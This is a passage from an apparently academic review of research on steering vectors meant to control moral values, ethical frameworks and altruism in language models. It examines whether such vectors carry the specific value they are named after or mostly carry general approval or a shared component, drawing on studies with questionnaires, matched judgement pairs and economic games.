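Shi argues against this reading with ten scenarios in which a rule and the consequences support opposite verdicts. Steering changed three of the ten answers to the rule-framed questions, all from wrong to right, and none of the ten answers to the consequence-framed questions. But if the three changes had fallen at random among the twenty answers, all three would have been rule-framed about 11% of the time. A general shift towards approval could also produce this pattern, because it would change only the answers close to the dividing line. The average shift on the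 consequence-framed questions was large, at 2.6, and Shi suggests that those answers stayed the same because the model was too confident in them.

Shi's classifier identified the framing of newly worded questions 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. Removing the framing direction from the model had almost no selective effect on its judgements. Shi therefore claims only that the model is sensitive to how a moral question is framed, not that it has adopted a way of moral reasoning.

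### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) based their vectors on moral foundations theory, which, like Schwartz's list of basic values, divides people's concerns into a few broad kinds. The five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and about 200 on social norms. Each vector was the model's average internal state on one foundation's scenarios minus its average on the social-norm scenarios. Social-norm scenarios are a better baseline than neutral text because subtracting them removes some of what moral scenarios share with ordinary breaches of convention.

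They added each vector to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had the models answer the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They calculated an expected rating for each item from the probabilities of the possible answers. In Llama, the score for the named foundation rose by the following amounts for each unit of steering strength:

| Foundation | Average vector | SAE features |
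|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 | 0.523 |
| Fairness | 0.191 | not given |
| Sanctity | 0.187 | not given |
| Loyalty | 0.081 | 0.301 |
| Authority | 0.041 | 0.234 |

At a slope of 0.239, α = 4 would add almost one point to the care score if the trend continues that far. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, so the vectors did not work by damaging the model.

Yu and colleagues suggest that authority and loyalty were hard to steer with the average vectors because training already teaches an assistant to follow instructions and be helpful. Authority and loyalty would then be part of what the model treats as a social norm, and subtracting the social-norm scenarios would remove them from the vectors. The stronger response to SAE features fits this explanation, but the steering strengths in the two columns use different units. The strength multiplies a vector of length one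 for the average vectors, while for the SAE features it is a multiple of each feature's maximum activation. The 5.7-fold gain reported for authority may therefore depend partly on the choice of units. In Qwen, the average vectors usually worked better than the features.

The fairness vector raised Llama's fairness score almost as much as the care vector raised its care score. But when Yu and colleagues used the same kind of vector to identify Reddit posts about fairness, it separated them poorly from non-moral posts, and at some layers in the wrong direction. This makes it less certain that the questionnaire score rose because the model became more concerned with fairness. The slopes also measure only each vector's effect on the foundation it is named after. If the care vector raised the loyalty score just as much, the model might simply have become more likely to agree with any moral statement.

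### A worked example about lying

The same difficulty arises with individual verdicts. Suppose a researcher builds a vector to make a model condemn lying, and tests it on these two sentences:

- "Lying to your sister about the money is"
- "Telling your sister the truth about the money is"

The score is the total probability of positive next words ("good", "right", "acceptable") minus that of negative ones ("bad", "wrong", "unacceptable"). The invented numbers below show the effects of two vectors. The last row adds a sentence unrelated to honesty.

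| Sentence about | Unsteered | Vector for general negativity | Vector for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to your sister | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Telling her the truth | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The coffee at the station | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Both vectors lower the score for lying by 0.3, so an experiment that used only the sentence about lying would find them equally successful, even with a random vector as a control. But the general vector also lowers the scores for telling the truth and for the coffee sentence, so the gap between truth and lie stays at 0.6. The honesty vector widens that gap to 1.0 and doesn't change the score for the coffee sentence.

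A careful test should therefore measure both the level of the scores and the gap between matched sentences, and should include non-moral judgements.

### A direction for approval of anything

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, carried out such a test on 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by some standard:

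| Standard | Phrase with a gap | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

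Liga and colleagues call the pairs about prudence, etiquette, and the quality of evidence or workmanship "normative", because they involve a standard of conduct that is not specifically moral. Five annotators, who did not know which kind each pair was meant to be, rated how far it was a moral matter on a scale from 0 to 3. Among the 227 pairs that passed this check, the moral pairs had an average rating of 2.8 and the normative pairs had an average of 0.2.

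The models completed sentences that began with each phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". In the main tests, two short sentences came before this, one about a sunny day being good and one about a flat tyre being bad, to prompt the model for a judgement. The score was the total probability of 14 positive words minus that of 14 negative words, as in the example about lying.

For the steering experiment, the researchers computed two vectors from the internal states at the last token:

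stance direction = average of (better version − worse version), over moral and normative pairs

category direction = average over moral phrases − average over normative phrases

The stance direction should represent approval or disapproval by any standard, and the category direction should represent whether the matter is moral, regardless of the verdict. Liga and colleagues calculated both directions from half of the moral and normative pairs, then added them to the states of the other half and of all the descriptive pairs. They tried three depths in each model and strengths up to twice the vector's length, and compared the results with those from five random directions of the same length.

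Adding the stance direction once, three quarters of the way through the network, raised the scores of both versions of a pair by 40 to 240% of the gap between them, and typically by 70 to 150%. The rise occurred in all 14 models, with and without the word "morally", and was similar for moral, normative and descriptive pairs. In the example about lying, where the gap was 0.6, a rise of 100% would lift the lie from −0.2 to 0.4, the score that telling the truth had before steering. But the score for telling the truth would rise by the same amount, and the score for the coffee would rise too.

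The researchers found the same generality when they computed stance directions from the moral and normative pairs separately instead of mixing them. The two directions had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. A direction from the descriptive pairs alone was nearly as close, at 0.62 to 0.88. A researcher who subtracts "wrong" examples from "right" ones will therefore mostly get a vector for approval in general, even if every example is about morality.

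That probably applies to Liga and Yu's earlier experiment, in which they built vectors from permissive and restrictive moral sentences and tested for side effects only on factual prompts. It may also explain why Shi's framing vector raised approval for all kinds of question. If that vector overlapped with a general direction for approval, it would have changed verdicts without representing a style of moral reasoning.

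Experiments on attention heads support the same conclusion. In each model, Liga and colleagues used an earlier set of moral and neutral sentences to identify the ten heads that seemed most specific to moral prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the output of these heads with its average shrank the gap between better and worse versions by a median of 23% for moral pairs and 28% for normative pairs. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard set of moral test questions, removing the same heads cut the difference between acceptable and unacceptable cases by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random sets of ten heads. The heads are important for moral judgement, but the models also use them for other judgements.

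### A direction for moral matters

The category direction did carry the information it is named for. In prompts about what a phrase "is a matter of", adding this direction raised the probability of words such as "morality" by 6 to 39 percentage points in all 14 models, even for phrases about harvests.

When the prompt asked for a judgement without the word "morally", the same direction lowered the scores of every kind of phrase in every model, by 5 to 51% of the gap. If it had made the models apply moral standards more strictly, it should have affected the moral pairs most, but it did not consistently do so. Liga and colleagues suggest that the direction mostly carries the negative tone of moral subjects, which in their pairs include theft and cruelty. Consistent with this, it pointed partly away from the stance direction in most models.

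Yu and colleagues' foundation vectors are built in much the same way, from moral scenarios minus scenarios about social norms. Some of their questionnaire results may therefore reflect a stronger tendency to see matters as moral. A model with that tendency could rate statements about care more highly without judging any particular act differently. Yu and colleagues could check this by having the steered models judge matched pairs of acts, including pairs unrelated to care.

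The models use some information about the moral category when they judge. In the eight smallest models, Liga and colleagues calculated a second category direction from words such as "morality" and the names of the other standards, without using the pairs. Removing this direction or replacing it with the one for safety words narrowed the gap between better and worse versions of moral pairs by 2 to 11%, while the effect on descriptive pairs was at most 2%. Normative pairs changed about half as much as moral ones in three models and not at all in the others. Seven of the eight models showed this specific effect when the prompt left out "morally", but only one did when the prompt included it.

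These results are compatible with those from adding the first category direction, because adding a direction can push the model's state further than ordinary text would and bring out associations such as negative tone. Removing a direction tests whether the model was using it. The removal results suggest that the model's verdict depends mostly on a general process of evaluation and only slightly on recognising the matter as moral.

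The researchers also wrote pairs that differ only in who bears the risk, such as driving off without fastening your child's seat belt or your own. When the risk fell on someone else, the models distinguished good conduct from bad more sharply in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less sharply in none. Removing a few hundred neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs weakened judgements about risk to others and risk to oneself about equally in most models. Those neurons probably respond more to the danger than to whether it threatens someone else.

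Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature instead of an average difference does not avoid the problem. Liga and colleagues searched 14 sparse autoencoders for features that distinguish moral from neutral prompts. Most of the features they found detected the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. These features responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" 70 to 99% as strongly as to moral phrases, and their response to moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% when that word was missing. Someone who steered with such a feature might mistake it for a representation of morality.

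All these models are fairly small, and even those trained as assistants completed plain text without their usual chat format. Each judgement was a single word about a short phrase. A larger model that reasons at length about a difficult case may use the moral category more.

### Judging and playing

Controlled comparisons are easier to design for judgements than for games. Liga and colleagues could change the standard from morality to etiquette while keeping the form of the sentence, the answer words and the size of the edit almost the same. The prisoner's dilemma has no obvious counterpart to the sentence about the harvest. The closest are placebo tasks such as Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, which differ from a money-sharing game in much more than whether another person is involved.

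Moral judgements can also reveal effects of steering that don't appear in a model's moves in a game. In the example about lying, the vector for general negativity lowers the scores of both the lie and the truth by 0.3. A model that chose the option with the higher score would still tell the truth, because the gap between the scores has not changed. Steering along the stance direction could therefore change almost every verdict a model gives without changing its moves in a game. Researchers who recorded only the moves might then conclude that the vector had no effect.

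Unlike moral judgements, games show what a model will give up. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma loses a player one or two points whatever the other player does, whereas a model can call defection wrong without losing anything. By varying the payoffs, a researcher can estimate the weight w that a player gives to the other's points, and see whether steering changes it. A fall in the score for "Lying to your sister" from −0.2 to −0.5 can't be interpreted this way, because the experiment doesn't measure how much money the model would give up to be honest. Games also test how a model responds to a partner's behaviour, which a verdict on a finished story does not.

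A model may judge acts and choose between them through partly different mechanisms. Liga and colleagues had their models choose between the two versions of each pair, labelled A and B. The models picked the better version in a median of 90% of pairs. Removing the ten heads reduced their preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. But the effect was larger than that of every random set in only 6 of the 14 models, and in two models the preference grew stronger. The heads that matter for calling an act wrong are therefore not always needed for choosing against it. Anyone using a moral vector to make a model cooperate would have to test it on the model's moves in a game as well as its verdicts, and none of these six studies had a steered model play a game.

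## Whether a moral vector carries the value it is named after

Liga and colleagues found that vectors built from moral judgements mostly represent general approval, whether of kindness or of good manners. A vector for a particular moral value can be similarly unspecific. A vector for Kantian ethics may make a model moralise more without making it more Kantian, and a vector for benevolence may also promote tradition or ambition. Anyone who wants a model to favour one value over another needs to rule out these effects, but the usual controls cannot do so.

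### What a random vector cannot show

Suppose a researcher makes a steering vector by recording a model's internal state when it is told to reason as a Kantian and subtracting its state under a neutral instruction. The Kantian instruction differs from the neutral one in requiring an ethical theory and in specifying Kant's. The vector contains both differences, so either may raise a score for Kantian reasoning. Most steering experiments compare the steered model with an unsteered one, and the better ones also try a random vector of the same length, but neither comparison shows which difference raised the score.

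The invented numbers below describe two such vectors. Both raise the Kantian score by 0.20, but all of vector A's effect comes from a general increase in ethical theory, while three quarters of vector B's effect is specific to Kant.

| Kantian score, compared with | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered answers | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Answers steered with a random vector | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Answers steered with a utilitarian vector built the same way | 0.00 | +0.15 |

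Only the last comparison, with a vector for a rival theory, distinguishes A from B. The rival vector has the same general push towards ethical theory, so subtracting its effect removes that push from the result. Subtracting the effect of a random vector leaves the push in, because a random vector does not come from an instruction and has no such push.

### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026) formally tested this comparison in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They chose Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism, which judges each act separately by its effect on people's welfare. A Kantian and an act utilitarian may both condemn deceiving a friend, the Kantian because it treats the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian because it reduces overall welfare. Xu and Sun therefore scored the reasons in an answer rather than its verdict.

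The researchers built the vectors from 64 published dilemmas and tested them on eight others, and later on 24 more. For each dilemma, they recorded the model's state after layer 20 under two instructions. The neutral instruction requested a decision and a brief explanation, and the other also named and defined one of the theories. They turned the differences between the two states into vectors of length one, using the average, the first principal component or the weights of a classifier. They then added each vector at layer 20, both at the end of the prompt and at every token the model wrote.

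An LLM judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both theories. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. The total divided by six is the score Y, which runs from 0 to 1. With v_K for the Kantian vector and v_U for the utilitarian one, the specificity of each is

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

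Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

Spec(K) is how much higher the Kantian score is with the Kantian vector than with the utilitarian one. Xu and Sun report the average of Spec(K) and the corresponding figure for the utilitarian score. If one vector simply has a stronger effect than the other, one figure usually rises and the other falls, so averaging mostly cancels the difference in strength.

Xu and Sun set a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the judge's six-point scale, as the smallest gain they considered useful. They used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test could not show that the vectors lack specificity, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. They calculated the highest average specificity still reasonably compatible with the data (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). They concluded that specificity was too small to be useful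 only if this figure fell below 1/12 and a second statistical test confirmed the result.

### Prompting separates the theories, but the vectors do not

On the first eight test dilemmas, switching between a Kantian and a utilitarian instruction changed a theory's score by 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and on whether the instruction defined the theory or only named it. The vectors had almost no such effect. Their effect fell below the margin in all 18 combinations of three recipes, two positive strengths and three models. The table gives the results for the average-difference vectors at the higher strength, α = 3, over all 32 test dilemmas.

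| Model | Effect of prompting | Specificity of vectors | Upper limit | Pairs of vectors giving identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The last column does not depend on a judge. If the Kantian and utilitarian vectors lead a model to write the same text, no scoring method can find a difference between them. On the first eight dilemmas, the identical answers from Llama and OLMo at this strength all differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. About two thirds of Qwen's identical answers were the same as the unsteered answer, which shows only that neither vector had any effect on those answers.

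One dilemma concerns a teacher who suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer appealed to fairness and due process and mentioned the harm to an innocent student. It scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When the instruction named Kantian ethics, the scores were 1.00 and 0.00, respectively. With either vector at α = 3, the model wrote nearly the same text as without steering, and its scores did not change.

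This example points to a weakness of the main experiment. Steering had little effect of any kind, and two vectors that hardly affect a model will naturally have similar effects. Even the higher strength was only a sixth to a half of the natural length, which is the length of the average difference between the instructions. Three vectors raised the score for their own theory by about 0.1 on four dilemmas used for tuning, but lowered it slightly on the test dilemmas.

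Xu and Sun's experiments with stronger steering are therefore more informative. At the vectors' natural length, specificity was 0.02 or 0.03 in all three models. At twice that length, it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.05 in Qwen and 0.14 in OLMo, and the OLMo figure is above the margin. But both of OLMo's vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, and answer quality fell below the researchers' limits. Vectors made from instructions that only named the theories reached 0.12 in OLMo at their natural length, again because both lowered the utilitarian score, but by different amounts. Neither OLMo result shows that the utilitarian vector carries the value it is named after, since it made answers less utilitarian.

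### The part the vectors share

The geometry of the vectors explains why they behave so similarly. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part, s, and a part that distinguishes them, d:

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

Here s is half the sum of the two vectors and d is half their difference. If both vectors have length r and their cosine similarity is c, then

|d|² = (r² + r² − 2r²c) / 4 = r²(1 − c) / 2

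The cosine similarity between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors averaged 0.85 in OLMo and 0.90 in the other two models. At an in-between value of 0.875, the distinguishing part, d, makes up about 6% of each vector's squared length (|d|² = 0.0625r²), and the shared part makes up the other 94%. d is then a quarter as long as the whole vector, so steering at α = 4 moves the model's state by only 1 along the direction that separates the theories.

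To find out what s represents, Xu and Sun recorded how other instructions shift the model's state. An instruction to apply an ethical framework, without saying which, produced a shift much like s. An unrelated paragraph of similar length produced a less similar shift, so s is not just the effect of a longer prompt. Vectors for virtue ethics and two contract theories of morality contained the same component. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective also produced much of it, and their shared part had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with s. The component seems to represent a request to adopt some stated perspective, whether ethical or not.

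Adding s alone moved answers towards Kantian reasoning in every model, by between a seventh and a third of the effect of prompting. Much of this may be a side effect of disturbing the model, since a random vector of the same length also moved answers that way, by about a tenth of the effect of prompting. The shift from s was clearly larger than the shift from the random vector only in OLMo. A researcher who built only a Kantian vector could easily mistake this shift for success, while one who built only a utilitarian vector might conclude that the method doesn't work.

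The obvious remedy is to steer along d alone. Yuan and colleagues similarly subtracted a utilitarian direction from a deontological one, which removes what the two have in common. In Xu and Sun's experiment, such a vector at its natural length had about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than that of a random vector as long as the framework vectors. Steering harder along d produced between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's effect before the answers became too poor, while random vectors produced at most an eighth. At eight times the natural length, the effect was just under half of prompting's in Llama and Qwen, but the answers got worse, and OLMo kept writing until it reached the length limit.

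This looks much worse than the close control Yuan and colleagues achieved, but they measured which theory the model named, not how it reasoned, and they adjusted the steering for each dilemma.

Another experiment by Xu and Sun suggests why an instruction has so much more effect than a vector. They ran the neutral prompt but replaced the state at its last token, in every layer, with the state from the prompt that defined a theory. The model then assigned the next word the same probabilities as it would have with that prompt, but the rest of its answer barely reflected the theory, with a specificity of at most 0.02. A model can attend to the words of an instruction throughout its answer, and copying the state at one position does not supply those words.

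The model may therefore hold information about a theory that a steering vector does not convey. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five ethical frameworks in the internal states of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They found partly distinct representations of the frameworks, although the classifiers relied somewhat on the wording of the test templates.

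### A pair of vectors that passes, and the limits of the scores

To check that a vector could pass the test, Xu and Sun applied the same method to an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. At twice their natural length, the tone vectors had a specificity of 0.28 in Llama, 0.22 in OLMo and 0.28 in Qwen, which is between a quarter and four tenths of the effect of prompting for tone. Each vector moved answers towards its own tone, and a second judge also put every pair above the margin.

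The tone vectors overlap much less, with cosine similarities of 0.2 to 0.5, so the distinguishing part makes up 25 to 40% of their squared length. This accounts for much of the gap between tone and framework steering. The full difference between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors is about half as long as either vector, so adding four times that difference is about as large a push as doubling a framework vector. Relative to prompting, it has roughly the same effect as the doubled tone vectors. Tone may still be somewhat easier to steer, because the tone vectors have this effect even though part of their length comes from a component they share.

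The scores for Kantian reasoning are less certain. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, rescored 720 answers per model. Its utilitarian scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.43 to 0.68, but its Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34 and were 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average. The judges probably applied different standards for what counts as applying Kant's theory to a case. An appeal to fairness and honesty, like OLMo's in the cheating dilemma, might meet one standard and not the other.

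This disagreement mainly weakens the claim that larger pushes along d work. In Llama and OLMo, the second judge disagreed with the first about several vectors, including some that pushed along d in the Kantian direction, which it found had no effect or the opposite effect. Both judges put the average-difference vectors below the margin in every model, and the identical answers can be identified without a judge.

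The experiment also covered only two theories and three fairly small models, with no human scores. It did not measure verdicts in cases where the theories conflict, such as a lie that would save a life. It tested vectors that add a fixed amount to the model's state, so a trained or more complex intervention might separate the theories better. Specificity did reach 0.09 in one test at another layer of Llama, but results at nearby layers did not confirm it.

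### Vectors for a whole set of values

Research on larger sets of values appears to give more support to the idea that steering vectors capture the values they are named after. In Schwartz's theory, basic values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring for others and being dependable, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and dominance, tend to conflict. If the vectors capture these values, vectors for compatible values should be similar and vectors for opposed values should not.

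*Steering Geometry* tests this with 20 values, placed 18 degrees apart. Its authors collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one meant to be neutral about it, and built a vector for each value from a sample of 200. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. They then compared these 190 figures with the ones the circle predicts:

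predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between the two values)

The match depended on the method used to make the vectors. Four methods use differences between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer: contrastive activation addition (CAA), a version based on sparse autoencoders (SAS), and two that rotate the state or move it along a curved path. Three others adjust the vector until the model prefers the desired answer. The table gives the rank correlation with the circle and the percentage-point increase in how often the steered model chose the answer expressing the target value.

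| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: correlation | Qwen3.5-9B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: correlation | Llama-3.1-8B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (activation differences) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA (activation differences) | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer (activation differences) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer (activation differences) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO (fitted to answers) | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
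| OPT (fitted to answers) | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer (fitted to answers) | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

In Qwen, two of the methods fitted to answers steered nearly as well as most of the others but did not reproduce the human pattern. So a vector can produce the intended answers without having the relationships to other vectors that its name implies. But in Llama, three of the four methods based on activation differences gained more than twice as much as any of the fitted methods, so the two groups don't always steer equally well.

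The correlations are real but moderate. A rank correlation of 0.51 means the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank. The p-values (below 10⁻¹³ in the best case) are too small, because they were calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, but the pairs come from only 20 vectors. The correlation for CAA fell by almost half, to 0.24, in the version of Qwen trained as an assistant.

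Some of the pattern may come from the data, because many of the arguments are labelled with several values. One argument about helping strangers, for example, could make the vectors for caring and equality more alike. When the researchers used data in which about half of the examples had a single label, the correlation for CAA fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. Both were still well above the correlations for the models' unsteered activations. Rewording all the questions and answers made little difference to CAA, so the pattern does not depend on particular phrases.

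Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, constructed their examples more carefully. When they had GPT-4o write texts for and against "security", the texts in favour were full of words such as "digital" and "financial", so the vector would have represented those topics too. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive example to express the opposite value in the same situation. The positive and negative examples now shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, up from 3.

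Their method, ConVA, trains a classifier with weights w and offset b to tell the two groups apart, and uses v = w/|w| as the steering vector. It adds just enough of v to bring the classifier's probability for the value up to a chosen level P₀:

h′ = h + εv, where ε = (log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w · h − b) / |w|

If the probability is already high enough, or a separate detector finds that the prompt is unrelated to values, the method adds no vector. Three people judged answers from Llama 2 7B Chat for ten of Schwartz's values. They found that 79 to 87% of answers with ConVA put the target value first, compared with 47 to 52% for CAA and 30 to 43% when the prompt told the model to play someone with that value. ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to violate the value.

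These effects are large, but Jin and colleagues scored only the target value. One of their questions is whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal or modern celebrations. A vector that made the model more likely to answer yes to any question would count as a success for tradition. Their vectors for related values were similar, as the theory predicts, but so were the vectors for security and self-direction, which the theory treats as opposed.

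### Spillover and attempts to remove it

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured the values they did not intend to change. They steered answers to questions about climate change towards one of four concerns: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or future generations. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given concern. The net steering effect is

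net effect = share of wins on the target concern − average share of wins on the other three

In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors computed from the difference between a persona with one of the concerns and a neutral prompt had cosine similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8 with one another. Pan and colleagues attribute this overlap to a general shift towards expressing opinions. A vector that made answers more opinionated about everything would have a net effect of zero. The net effect of these vectors was about 1% in that model and 5.9% in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

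The correction subtracts the overlap between vectors before steering. Suppose two vectors of length one, v₁ and v₂, have a cosine similarity of 0.7. Adding v₁ also moves the state by 0.7 along v₂. Adding 1.96v₁ − 1.37v₂ instead moves it by 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 ≈ 1 along v₁ and by 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 ≈ 0 along v₂. With more vectors, the inverse of the matrix of their cosine similarities gives the coefficients.

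In the 3B model, the correction raised the net effect to 14.0%. Without the correction, the model steered towards accuracy talked about cost savings when asked how to persuade a landlord to improve insulation. With it, the model recommended photographs and measurements of the insulation's performance. But the share of wins on the target concern rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%, while the share on the other concerns fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, so most of the improvement came from giving the other concerns less emphasis than an unsteered answer would. A written instruction alone had a net effect of 16.9%, and combining it with corrected steering gave 27.7%. The correction helped less in the larger Llama model, where the net effect remained below 5%, and in Qwen2.5-7B.

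Pan and colleagues also tried vectors from classifiers, which overlapped very little. These had almost no net effect in the 8B model, although in the 3B model they did about as well as the uncorrected persona vectors. ConVA also uses a classifier and succeeded, but Jin and colleagues trained it to distinguish texts that express a value from texts that express its opposite, whereas Pan and colleagues trained theirs to recognise whether a question involved a concern. When Xu and Sun used the same contrast for classifiers and averages, the resulting vectors were nearly identical, so the choice of examples appears to matter more than how the vector is calculated.

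In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) changed the examples to isolate each value. They used 21 company values, such as confidentiality, integrity and innovation, and three models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. They first compared answers that followed all the values relevant to a workplace scenario with answers that violated all of them. The resulting vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 with one another, because each mostly represented following the rules rather than breaking them.

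They then compared answers to a prompt that listed all the relevant values with answers to one that left out a single value. They kept a pair only if a judge found that the omitted value was the one the model stopped following, and that both answers still followed at least half of the others. The average size of the cosine similarity fell to 0.09 in Qwen, 0.10 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. Part of this drop could be noise. Only 384 pairs remained in Qwen, about 18 per value, and averages of so few examples contain random components that are almost always nearly at right angles to one another.

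Less overlap did not give Mittal and colleagues separate control of the values. They divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the changes in compliance with the other values. The result was −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. On average, steering towards a value made Qwen and Mistral follow it less, and in Phi it changed compliance with the other values more than with the target.

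When the prompt also listed the values, the method increased the share of scenarios in which the model followed every relevant value. The share rose from 60.5% to 72.6% in Phi, from 67.4% to 69.6% in Qwen and from 72.1% to 75.2% in Mistral, though the gains in Qwen and Mistral were not statistically significant. These results come from a single vector that combined all 21 values, so they are evidence of better compliance in general, not evidence that a vector carries the particular value it is named after.

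### Two descriptions of the same vectors

*Steering Geometry* finds human-like relationships between value vectors, while Xu and Sun, Pan and colleagues, and Mittal and colleagues find vectors that differ too little to control values separately. Much of the apparent conflict arises because *Steering Geometry* subtracts the average of all the vectors, which removes the shared component that dominated in the other three studies.

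Suppose four values are evenly spaced around a circle, and each value's vector is the sum of a part shared by all four, with 90% of the squared length, and a distinguishing part with the other 10%. The distinguishing parts of neighbouring values are at right angles, and those of opposed values point in opposite directions.

| Pair of values | Similarity of the full vectors | Similarity after subtracting the average |
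|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.9 | 0 |
| Opposed | 0.8 | −1 |

With the average subtracted, the vectors fit the theory perfectly. But steering with the full vectors would have much the same effect even for opposed values. This may explain why Jin and colleagues found similar vectors for security and self-direction, since they compared their vectors without subtracting an average.

*Steering Geometry* also studied behaviour, by steering towards each value and measuring how often the model chose answers expressing each of the others. It reports that methods that matched the circle better promoted compatible values and suppressed opposed ones. But it first subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each value. Suppose steering towards caring makes the model choose answers expressing dependability 12 percentage points more often and answers expressing dominance 8 points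 more often. If the average rise across all values is 10 points, the adjusted figures are +2 and −2, so dominance appears to have fallen even though the model chose it more often.

The adjustment is reasonable for testing whether a vector favours some values over others, but a user of the steered model would experience the unadjusted changes. A general rise is likely because each answer expressing a value was paired with one meant to be neutral about that value. A vector that favoured value-laden answers of any kind would therefore raise all 20 scores.

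The two sets of findings are therefore compatible if the vectors contain a large shared part and a small part with some human-like structure. In Xu and Sun's experiment, large pushes along d had an effect, at least by the first judge's scores, which suggests that the small part can influence a model. Differences in method are a weaker explanation for why Mittal and colleagues' vectors failed to control individual values even after most of the overlap was gone. Noise in their vectors may be responsible, or the model's later layers may mix the values again.

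A researcher could connect the two lines of work by applying the competing-target test to opposed values from Schwartz's circle, such as caring and dominance. They would steer with the full vector for each value, score both values in every answer, then repeat the test after subtracting the average vector. If the part the vectors share is as large as the other studies suggest, the full vectors should raise both scores, and only the adjusted vectors should move them in opposite directions.

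## How the choice of measure changes the result

Researchers can score a steered model on the probabilities it assigns to words, the move it chooses, the money it gives away or the reasons it offers. Steering can change these measures by very different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. Two experiments with the same vector could therefore reach different conclusions about cooperation just because they used different measures.

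### Three scores for the same answers

Sun and Zhang compared several measures in one experiment. They added their altruism vector to Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 and had the model play six one-round games: the dictator, trust and ultimatum games, the fishing game, the prisoner's dilemma and an apology game. In the apology game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. The model stated each decision and briefly justified it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then rated the response for altruism from 0 to 100 and separately extracted the decision.

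The third score measures how far the model's internal state points along the altruism vector x:

s = a · x

Here a is the average activation at layer 20 over the whole response. In runs without steering, instructions to be altruistic raised both this score and the ratings. For a steered model the score would be of little use, because replacing a with a + βx raises s by β|x|² even if not a word of the response changes. (Sun and Zhang write the steering strength as β.)

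At a steering strength of 3, the average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 to $55. In the explanations, the word "kind" appeared about 1.1 times per response, up from 0.02, and "utility" almost disappeared.

Negative steering had less consistent effects. Down to a strength of −2, it made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger negative steering raised its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. The higher offers could also come from disruption, since responses became less coherent at high strengths of either sign. A model that named whole dollar amounts at random would give about $50 on average, compared with $15 without steering, so disruption alone would look like generosity. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much disruption contributes at each strength,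 including to the rise to $55.

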